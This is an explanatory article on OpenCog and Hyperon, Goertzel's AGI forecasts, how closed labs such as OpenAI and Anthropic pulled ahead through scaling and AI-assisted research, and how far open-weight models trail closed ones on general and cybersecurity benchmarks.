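When Goertzel sat down with colleagues to plan the work, he noticed that "we don't yet actually have that battery of cognitive tasks". He tried to devise some simple, elegant tasks and failed, so he and several language models designed a large collection that includes a maze, a robot garden and a virtual science lab. He said the hypothesis that the agents would get steadily better at improving themselves "remains to be demonstrated", and listed several ways it could fail, including that the mechanisms might not work together.

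An agent called Max has worked with about 60 AGI researchers since February 2026, and another, Oma, has talked with an open community of more than 8,000 people since April. On 8 December, SingularityNET opened a test version of Omega Hive, a platform for teams of such agents, with 100 places at first and more invitations each week. Users can ask a team to plan, write and test a small app. When an agent makes a mistake, users can trace it to the belief that caused it, see who supplied that belief, and correct it.

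Goertzel had been using his own Omega Hive for his research. He said that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code had helped but needed him to step in too often, and that Omega's agents had a self-awareness and sense of purpose he had not found elsewhere. He is an experienced user, but he also designed much of the system and leads the organisation that offers it. Until the planned tests exist, his impression is weak evidence that Hyperon makes a language model more capable. The ability to inspect and correct a belief is easier to verify, and could be useful even if the agents are no cleverer than their rivals.

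### The other AtomSpace

Linas Vepstas did not move to Hyperon. OpenCog's GitHub page describes the original AtomSpace as "active, stable and supported" as of 2025 and lists Hyperon separately as a project of SingularityNET. Vepstas also offers companies full-time paid support for the original.

Vepstas's version is developing in its own direction. One research project sends data from the AtomSpace to graphics chips, and others deal with learning, perception and the control of attention. An experimental layer also lets Hyperon programs run on the old AtomSpace, so the two systems remain partly connected.

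Seventeen years after OpenCog published its code, the person who wrote much of the AtomSpace was still looking for volunteers. The page has a "HELP WANTED" section for bored programmers and for academics who want to combine symbolic AI with neural networks. According to the page, there are "far more ideas and possibilities than there is time or money".

SingularityNET wrote most of Hyperon afresh instead of copying the existing code, so this is not quite a fork, but the effect is similar. Vepstas could continue with a design he believed in after the project's founder had abandoned the code, which an employee of a closed lab could not have done. But a project that had never had enough developers now had two AtomSpaces to maintain, and an improvement to one does not automatically reach the other.

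### A community or a staff?

The token brought OpenCog's successors a much larger audience. Tens of thousands of people have owned the alliance's tokens or tried to, and thousands have joined the community where Oma operates. Few of them need to write code, since token buyers may only want the price to rise and people who chat with Oma are only using it.

The group that builds the software looks far smaller. Hyperon's 2023 overview lists 14 authors, but some had only minor roles in the project and some major contributors are not listed. It names Alexey Potapov, Andre Senna and Matthew Iklé as major co-creators, and describes growing the developer community as future work. SingularityNET's foundation also develops OmegaClaw, whose developers Goertzel calls "my own team".

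On this evidence, token funding mainly produced an organisation with its own developers, along with many investors and users. That may have been a sensible use of the money, since salaries are a more reliable way to get dull work done than appeals to volunteers. But the result is still far from the movement Goertzel described in 2016. He is trying to involve more people through hackathons, an incubation lab at a university in Chennai and a master's programme in California.

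### OpenBGI and the next deadline

In May 2026, Goertzel announced another organisation, OpenBGI. He explains in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that BGI stands for "beneficial general intelligence" and that the project will have two parts. The OpenBGI Foundation will hold the mission and the open-source code, while OpenBGI Labs will do business, mostly through joint ventures in fields such as medicine and robotics. SingularityNET and its allies will supply the decentralised network and any necessary tokens.

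The plan relies more on ordinary customers than SingularityNET did. Goertzel expects governments and regulated companies to hesitate to commit to an AGI that they cannot audit or that one board decision could redirect. He asked for investors, researchers and people who had already built and sold a technology business, and promised a separate appeal to the wider community.

Like OpenAI, OpenBGI is a non-profit with a company attached. Goertzel describes OpenAI, after it began to take investors' money, as a commercial company plus a non-profit "with no money and no teeth". He says that OpenBGI will avoid this through "irrevocable governance", but does not explain what legal terms would make it irrevocable. If Labs earns most of the money, it will also have most of the influence over what programmers work on. The public code is a better safeguard, because if Labs changed course, outsiders could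 continue from the last open version, provided they could pay for the work.

Goertzel wrote that human-level AGI could emerge in 12 to 18 months (between May and November 2027), but that it "could easily be 36–48 months instead". He based this partly on his belief that making language models bigger was no longer producing worthwhile gains. In the 2025 interview he had adopted the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029, plus or minus two or three years, and both new estimates fall within that range. In its 2011 roadmap, OpenCog had promised human-level AGI by 2021 at the latest.

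The new forecast could still be right despite the earlier missed deadline, and the field has moved much faster since 2021. But it appeared in an appeal for money and staff, and its shorter version left little time for Hyperon, whose developers were still designing tests for the system three months later. The forecast also covered AGI built by anyone, so it could come true without Hyperon. In a 2025 interview, Goertzel chose Google DeepMind as the major player most likely to succeed.

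## How did closed labs pull ahead?

In June 2018, while OpenCog's developers were still making their software stable enough to control a robot, OpenAI published a language model called GPT. Four researchers had trained it for a month on eight graphics cards. OpenCog could have afforded the hardware, but it had no method that kept improving as its developers spent more on it.

### A method that improved with size

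By January 2020, OpenAI's researchers could estimate how much improvement to expect. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and measured the loss of each, which is the average penalty −log *p* on text the network has not seen. If a developer divides the training compute *C* sensibly between a bigger network and more text, the loss *L* falls roughly as

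L ∝ C^(−0.05)

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Some of the paper's trends held over a range of more than ten million to one.

This made large models a much safer investment than OpenCog. A lab could test ideas on small networks, fit a curve to the results, and predict the loss of a giant network before paying for it. OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's loss this way, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Goertzel and Wigmore, by contrast, had told OpenCog's supporters to expect little from the system until most of it was finished.

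The formula also implies diminishing returns, since each further 11% reduction in loss takes ten times as much compute as the one before. It does not predict what a model with a lower loss can do, which determines whether the extra compute is worthwhile. The results in 2020 were encouraging, as GPT-3 could often learn a new task, such as translating a sentence, from a few examples in the user's request.

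### What open research supplied

Most of what the closed labs built on was public. The T in GPT stands for "transformer", a type of neural network that eight researchers, most of them at Google, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Google also published code for it.

A transformer lets each token collect information from other tokens. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with another's key to get a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions:

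Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

Here Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into shares. In "The duck ate the bread because it was hungry," if "duck" scores 2 and "bread" scores 0 for the word "it", and we ignore the other words, "duck" gets e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%, of the attention from "it", and "bread" gets 12%. Training adjusts the weights so that useful words get high scores.

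Earlier language networks usually read words one at a time. During training, a transformer processes every token in a passage at once, almost entirely through matrix multiplication, so unlike OpenCog's AtomSpace, it could make efficient use of thousands of graphics chips.

The labs took a lot more from open work. Researchers at the University of Montreal published an earlier form of attention in 2014. In 2020, OpenAI made PyTorch, Facebook's open-source library, its standard tool for building networks. Goertzel had listed Google's TensorFlow and similar packages from Facebook and Microsoft among the open AI projects he welcomed. About 60% of GPT-3's training mix came from Common Crawl, a non-profit that gives away copies of billions of web pages. As late as 2022, DeepMind published a finding that saved its rivals a lot of money. With the same compute, a model with 70 billion weights trained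 on more text beat one with 280 billion.

The closed labs could use open research without having to give anything back. But OpenCog's developers could read the same papers and download the same libraries, so open research explains the labs' quick start better than it explains why they pulled ahead of open projects.

### Money, staff and revenue

The table compares successive OpenAI models with the $5 million a year that Goertzel had wanted for OpenCog.

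| Model | Weights | Training compute (operations) | Cost of one training run | Equivalent time at $5 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (2018) | 117 million | About 8 × 10¹⁹ | Not published | – |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | About 2 × 10²¹ | About $50,000, for a copy by two students | 4 days |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | About $4.6 million | 11 months |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Undisclosed | About 2 × 10²⁵ | More than $100 million | More than 20 years |

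The research group Epoch AI estimated the compute used to train GPT-2 and GPT-4. The cloud company Lambda estimated GPT-3's training cost, and the cost figure for GPT-4 comes from Sam Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive. By Lambda's estimate, training GPT-3 in 2020 cost about as much as Goertzel wanted to fund 33 people for a year.

OpenAI has not published the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. ChatSlide's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived With GPT-6 Astra* quotes Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, as calling it "by far" the company's largest training run and the first on more than 100,000 graphics chips. If 100,000 chips each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second for 90 days, the total would be about 8 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 2,500 times the total for GPT-3. At $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $650 million, or 130 years of OpenCog's hoped-for budget. These assumptions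 are illustrative, but the true figure would have to be far lower to change the comparison.

Money also let closed labs concentrate their staff on a single project. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in 2023 that nearly everyone at the company had worked for a very long time to produce GPT-4. Most of OpenCog's developers, by contrast, had to fit the project around contract work on robots and data analysis.

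After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, customers began to pay a substantial part of its costs. In *OpenAI Is Losing & Will Continue to Lose*, suisuss collected figures from leaks and press reports that put the company's revenue at about $28 million in 2022, $1.6 billion in 2023 and $13.1 billion in 2025. OpenAI still lost about $8 billion in 2025, but its revenue gave investors a reason to cover the shortfall. It later raised $122 billion in one round, according to *OpenAI Closes $122B Round at $852B Valuation*.

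*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the document that Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, filed before selling shares to the public. The company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive by $3.9 billion. A better model brings in customers, their payments help a lab raise capital, and the capital pays for the chips that train the next model.

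The cycle can also reverse. Anthropic has committed to spend about $800 billion on computing, six times the cash it had. If larger models stopped attracting enough customers, the company would still have to pay for much of that. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) names these commitments and the unpredictability of Anthropic's largest customers as threats to its stability.

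### How OpenAI closed

OpenAI started with plans to share its work. In May 2015, Altman suggested to Elon Musk that they start a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of non-profit. When OpenAI launched that December, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents. It also announced $1 billion in pledges, but later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

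In January 2016, after somebody sent Musk a link to Scott Alexander's post on the dangers of open AI, Sutskever replied privately that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the result, he wrote, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He said sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered, "Yup."

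OpenAI published this exchange in 2024 after Musk sued it for abandoning its mission. The company regards the emails as proof that Musk knew openness would be temporary. Critics conclude that OpenAI attracted idealistic researchers with a promise of openness that its leaders already expected to limit. Both readings fit the emails. The people who joined or donated had seen only the public announcement, which gave no hint that the openness would end.

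The need for money pushed in the same direction. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its budget, and its leaders concluded that building AGI would cost billions of dollars a year. Musk agreed with this estimate and proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. He left the board in 2018.

In March 2019, OpenAI created a company under the non-profit's control that could take investors' money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Goertzel later wrote that he had expected money to take over once the software started to work. In 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares, and the non-profit kept about 26% of the company.

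The models closed in stages:

- **GPT-2 (February 2019).** OpenAI published the method but released only a version about a twelfth of the full size, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text. Some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. Two students at Brown University trained a copy by August, and OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.
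- **GPT-3 (2020).** OpenAI described the model in detail but kept the weights and sold access. It gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, few people could run such a large model anyway, and it could cut off customers who misused it.
- **GPT-4 (March 2023).** OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety.

Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI complained that the 98-page report on GPT-4 disclosed nothing about its training data. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was then the more important reason for withholding details, though safety would matter more later. He also called OpenAI's early openness a mistake. The safety argument had been easier to believe for GPT-2, when OpenAI had few customers and published its methods. By 2023, secrecy protected a valuable product, and outsiders could not tell how much OpenAI would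 have withheld for safety alone.

### Goertzel's forecasts about scaling

Goertzel thought the labs were spending their money on the wrong thing. In a July 2020 blog post, he praised GPT-3 but denied that it was on a path to AGI, and he expected diminishing returns from scaling up existing methods. He had good reasons for doubt at the time. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got only about 9% of five-digit sums right, so it had evidently not learned a general method of addition.

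Six years later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to AGI Society. OpenAI reported that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra then rewrote the proof in a form a computer could check, and verified it.

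These models descend from GPT-3, but besides making them larger, labs added a long stage of reinforcement learning. In this stage, a model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and the software adjusts the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had about the same loss after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

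Goertzel can fairly say that a bigger text predictor was not enough, but what it lacked came from training the same networks further, rather than from CogPrime's logic, attention economy and evolved programs. His OmegaClaw now runs on a language model.

Goertzel repeated the forecast in May 2026, in the appeal for OpenBGI. He wrote that the curve relating compute to capability had flattened over the last two generations of models. He said that ten times the compute now brought only about a twofold improvement on benchmarks, which he did not name, and that models were improving only slowly at long chains of reasoning. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence that progress was speeding up on three of four measures of capability, because of models trained to reason.

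The best public evidence on pretraining came in November, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code. Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing them would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Because the loss is a logarithm, the model's perplexity, or effective uncertainty about the next token, shrinks by about 14% a year at the new rate, instead of 2%.

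Part of this record supports Goertzel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training done after pretraining. Anyone who looked only at pretraining up to the end of 2025 could reasonably have called it a plateau, but the plateau had ended by the time Goertzel did so.

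The plateau may have been an engineering failure rather than a limit of the method. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problems, and then benefited all at once from two years of research and a stock of unused computing power. If so, the recent rate of progress is unlikely to last, but the plateau is weak evidence about what larger models can do.

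The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. Goertzel's claim was about the gain from each extra unit of compute, and a lab could in principle make the loss fall faster just by spending much more on compute.

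A study of Anthropic comes closer to testing the claim. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Anthropic was therefore getting more capability from each increase in compute, the opposite of what Goertzel described. On this evidence, his statement that the curve had flattened looks wrong, but better algorithms may have contributed more than size, in which case he could still argue that scaling alone is not enough.

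### "AGI has arrived"

Some people in the industry think the labs have already won. Jensen Huang first said in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). According to TechSpot, he based that claim on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. He repeated it on 6 September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained on Nvidia's chips. Brockman spoke of "the AGI era", but he was giving his own view and said only that people might eventually look back on this period as the time when AGI was created.

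The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if Astra could do every trivial thing that an eight-year-old can. Forrester, a consultancy, agrees with Huang on the main point and argues that critics such as Marcus have moved the standard for AGI towards superintelligence.

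The AGI Society, a research body whose annual conference Goertzel has led since 2006, published its assessment on 10 September, comparing Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests. The list starts with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. The AGI Society reports that Astra solved 96% of the levels in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with fewer actions than the median person. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and, using tools, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions.

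The Society counts these scores as evidence for several proposed components of general intelligence. It also notes that nobody had tested Astra on the other components and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. One of the stricter proposals, by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, requires a system to complete at least eight of ten very different tasks.

It also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. A model other than Astra produced the Navier–Stokes proof, so the proof is not evidence that Astra is generally intelligent. This is a sound objection to Brockman's claim that OpenAI had reached AGI, but it matters less when comparing OpenAI with OpenCog's successors, because OpenAI has both models. In the month when Brockman, OpenAI's president, made that claim, Goertzel's team had only recently begun to design tests to show whether Hyperon's parts help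 each other.

### Models that help to build the next model

The closed labs' newest advantage is that they can use their best models for AI research before anyone else has access to them. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to the company's systems in September 2026, and each engineer added over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

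The amount of code written is a poor measure of research, since AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before. When Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code earlier in 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated that this made each researcher a little over twice as productive. His argument, summarised in METR's *Notes*, rests on standard economic assumptions.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI does. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal messages and documents and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude graded it on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led"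 means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

Claude did none of the measured work entirely alone, but it at least collaborated on more than 90%. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, adds that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Claude assigned the grades itself, which makes them less convincing. Still, grading error could explain the whole increase only if that error had changed a great deal in six months.

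After its visit, the outside group METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. Lorica notes that the estimate of a doubled pace could range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other labs' models. Code output had therefore grown far more than the pace of progress, as one would expect if experiments still have to wait for chips and for people to decide what to try.

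Outsiders can see only part of the closed labs' progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could conclude that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. The unreleased models show continued acceleration. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did so to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

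Members of an open project can still pay for the released version of Claude, as Goertzel did when he used Claude Code for his research. But they get it later than Anthropic does, and few could afford to run 30,000 copies. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is to have its models take over building their successors, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

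## How close have open neural-network projects come to the closed labs?

Volunteers, universities and non-profits have trained large language models and published nearly everything about them. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published the weights of much stronger models while keeping their training data private. In December 2026, the best of these companies' models was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. Community models, some of which outsiders could help build, were much further behind.

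### Models built by communities

The table lists the main models from communities and public institutions. The compute figures come from the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) | Who supplied the computers | How it compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (EleutherAI, June 2021) | 6 billion | 1.5 × 10²² | Google | Level with a GPT-3 version of similar size |
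| GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI, February 2022) | 20 billion | 6 × 10²² | CoreWeave, a cloud company | Below the full GPT-3 |
| BLOOM (BigScience, July 2022) | 176 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | The French state | Roughly level with the original GPT-3 in English |
| OLMo 2 32B (Ai2, March 2025) | 32 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Ai2 | Above GPT-4o mini on Ai2's own set of tests |
| Apertus 70B (Swiss universities, September 2025) | 70 billion | 6 × 10²⁴ | The Swiss state | Roughly level with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B of 2024 |
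| Marin 32B (Stanford and others, October 2025) | 32 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Google | Above OLMo 2 32B |
| Olmo 3 32B (Ai2, November 2025) | 32 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Ai2 | Among the best open models of its size |

EleutherAI began in July 2020 on the chat service Discord, as a group of people who wanted an open equivalent of GPT-3. It came closer than OpenCog did to the movement Goertzel had in mind, because strangers worked together on a hard technical problem and had useful results within a year. They first assembled the Pile, a public collection of about 825 gigabytes of text, and then trained models on it.

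The volunteers depended on Google and CoreWeave for computers, and GPT-J used only about a twentieth of GPT-3's training compute. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a description, GPT-J scored 66%, a GPT-3 version of similar size scored 67%, and the full GPT-3 scored 79%. The volunteers had therefore learned to train a network about as well as OpenAI did, and the full GPT-3 scored higher mostly because it was larger.

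EleutherAI then stopped trying to match the largest models. It became a non-profit institute in 2023 and concentrated on research. That year it released the Pythia models, each with 154 copies saved at different points in training, so researchers can see when a network learns something. The largest has 12 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-NeoX-20B.

BigScience had the computing power that EleutherAI lacked. Hugging Face organised the project in 2021, and more than 1,000 researchers from about 70 countries took part. French research agencies gave it an estimated €3 million worth of computing time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. A much smaller engineering team trained the project's language model, BLOOM, on 384 chips over almost four months.

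BLOOM used about a quarter more compute than GPT-3, but it appeared two years later and was only about as good in English. By then OpenAI had trained newer versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions, and it released ChatGPT four months after BLOOM. BigScience had also wanted a multilingual model. BLOOM covers 46 human languages, and only about 30% of its training text was English. Goertzel and Hibbard had expected a varied group of contributors to produce a more capable system. BLOOM's varied contributors helped it cover more languages, but this did little for its scores on English tests.

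BigScience was a temporary project, and its members never trained a larger successor to BLOOM. Some of them moved on to BigCode, which built smaller models for programming.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, has lasted longer because it has paid staff and steady funding. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to its open models, about 30 times the annual budget that Goertzel wanted for OpenCog.

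Ai2 has used its computing power well. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. But Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI had released three months earlier, used nearly 60 times as much training compute as Olmo 3.

Marin, a project that researchers at Stanford University announced in May 2025, comes closest to building a language model the way programmers build Linux. Anyone can propose an experiment on its public GitHub page, others can criticise the plan before it starts, and the results are posted there even if the experiment fails. Marin's first model, with 8 billion parameters, beat the same-sized version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 14 of 19 standard tests. Llama 3.1 was already ten months old, and the most capable closed models were far ahead of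 both. Marin's developers share decisions that other projects keep private, but they needed Google to supply the chips.

A public project can evidently obtain as much compute as a successful company and still produce a weaker model, because it has different aims or lacks part of the method. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing the weights, data and training code of Apertus, a national model that took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2, which was released three months later and was much better at mathematics and programming. About 40% of Apertus's training text was in languages other than English, and the Swiss team had not yet added the long stage of reinforcement learning that makes models good at reasoning.

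Nathan Lambert, who helped build OLMo, listed the most important fully open models in an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). The newest was Olmo 3, which was then almost a year old. Lambert's timeline of open-weight models from companies has four entries for 2026.

### Models that companies release

DeepSeek, which belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, showed with its early models how cheaply a skilled company could follow the leading labs. It reported that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 each. That sum is close to what Goertzel wanted for one year of OpenCog, but it excludes the cost of staff, failed runs and years of earlier experiments.

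In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis combined scores from four tests that were popular when DeepSeek released V3. V3 scored 94.1, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, then seven months old, scored 95.5. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Moonshot's Kimi models, Z.ai's GLM models and Alibaba's Qwen models have since taken turns leading the open-weight rankings.

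Outsiders can adapt these models. A hospital, for example, could train one on its own records without sending them to an American lab. But the company releasing a model chooses the design, collects the data and completes the main training run before outsiders see anything. Outsiders can improve the finished model or build tools for it, but they have no say in the next one. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases, and none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

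Open development matters for the software around the models. Volunteers and employees of many companies maintain programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp, which run the models efficiently on different chips. This work, like work on Linux drivers, is easy to divide among many contributors. A company that publishes a model gets this help almost for free, but it must first pay to train the model.

Companies differ in how much they release and how freely others may use it. Lambert notes that Nvidia releases much of the data behind its Nemotron models. DeepSeek releases its models under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use and is much looser than Moonshot's.

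### How far behind?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an index that puts old and new models on one scale.

On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

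By this method, the gap grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model arrives. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and 93 days 29 days later. On the day earlier models were released, the gap was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026. The gaps at release show no clear trend.

Epoch AI repeated the comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 to reduce the effect of release dates. It found an average gap of four months, compared with three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, it resampled them many times and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. This threshold is generous to open-weight models, and the gap rose to six months when Epoch AI required the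 open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's.

The gap in cybersecurity looks larger. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compares models on a version of Epoch AI's index made up of cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led with 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

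Part of the difference between three months and six or seven comes from timing. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 18 August, so it was two months old when Epoch AI published its comparison. At release, it was about four to five and a half months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model behind Raschka's figure, came out in November. These two numbers alone are not enough to conclude that open-weight models are twice as far behind in cybersecurity as in general.

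The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) avoided the timing problem by comparing release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports how models did on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. The institute also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that test as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months, so the lag had shortened. Its American counterpart, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity when it came out, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed models.

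Mozilla estimated that the best open-weight models are 4.4 months behind the best closed models in the length of tasks they can complete. It used METR's measure of task length, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so at any given time the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

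| Measure | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Raschka) | 93 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 with the first closed model at its level |
| General index (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule | The best models on each day from January to May 2026 |
| Task length (Mozilla) | 4.4 months | Trends in the length of task that models can complete |
| Cybersecurity index (Barry) | 6–7 months | GLM-5.3 in October 2026 with closed models of March and April |
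| Cybersecurity tests (AISI) | 4–7 months | Release dates of GLM-5.2 and similar closed models |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*) | About 7 months | Understanding of photographs of partly built IKEA furniture |

All these figures probably make the open-weight models look closer than they are. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train them more heavily on the kinds of problems found in public tests. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

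Outsiders also cannot compare open-weight models with unreleased closed models. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They suggest that 114 days may have passed between the end of training for Claude Mythos, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations, and the release of its general-access counterpart, Claude Fable 5. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 for as long, the real gap between it and Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been 207 days (93 + 114), or almost seven months. Moonshot also takes time to release a model after training it, which would reduce that figure. But the closed labs say they are holding back stronger models for safety reasons, so the hidden part of the gap may be growing.

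### How followers catch up

The open-weight companies have done this with far less money. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, two of the main Chinese developers. A follower can make up for some of the spending gap by copying methods and learning from the leader's models.

A leading lab helps its competitors just by releasing a product. When OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it did not explain how it had trained the model. But the preview showed that long reasoning worked, so several labs could invest in the idea with much less risk. DeepSeek released R1 four months later and described its method in a paper, which saved the next developers even more effort. Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs and talk to each other.

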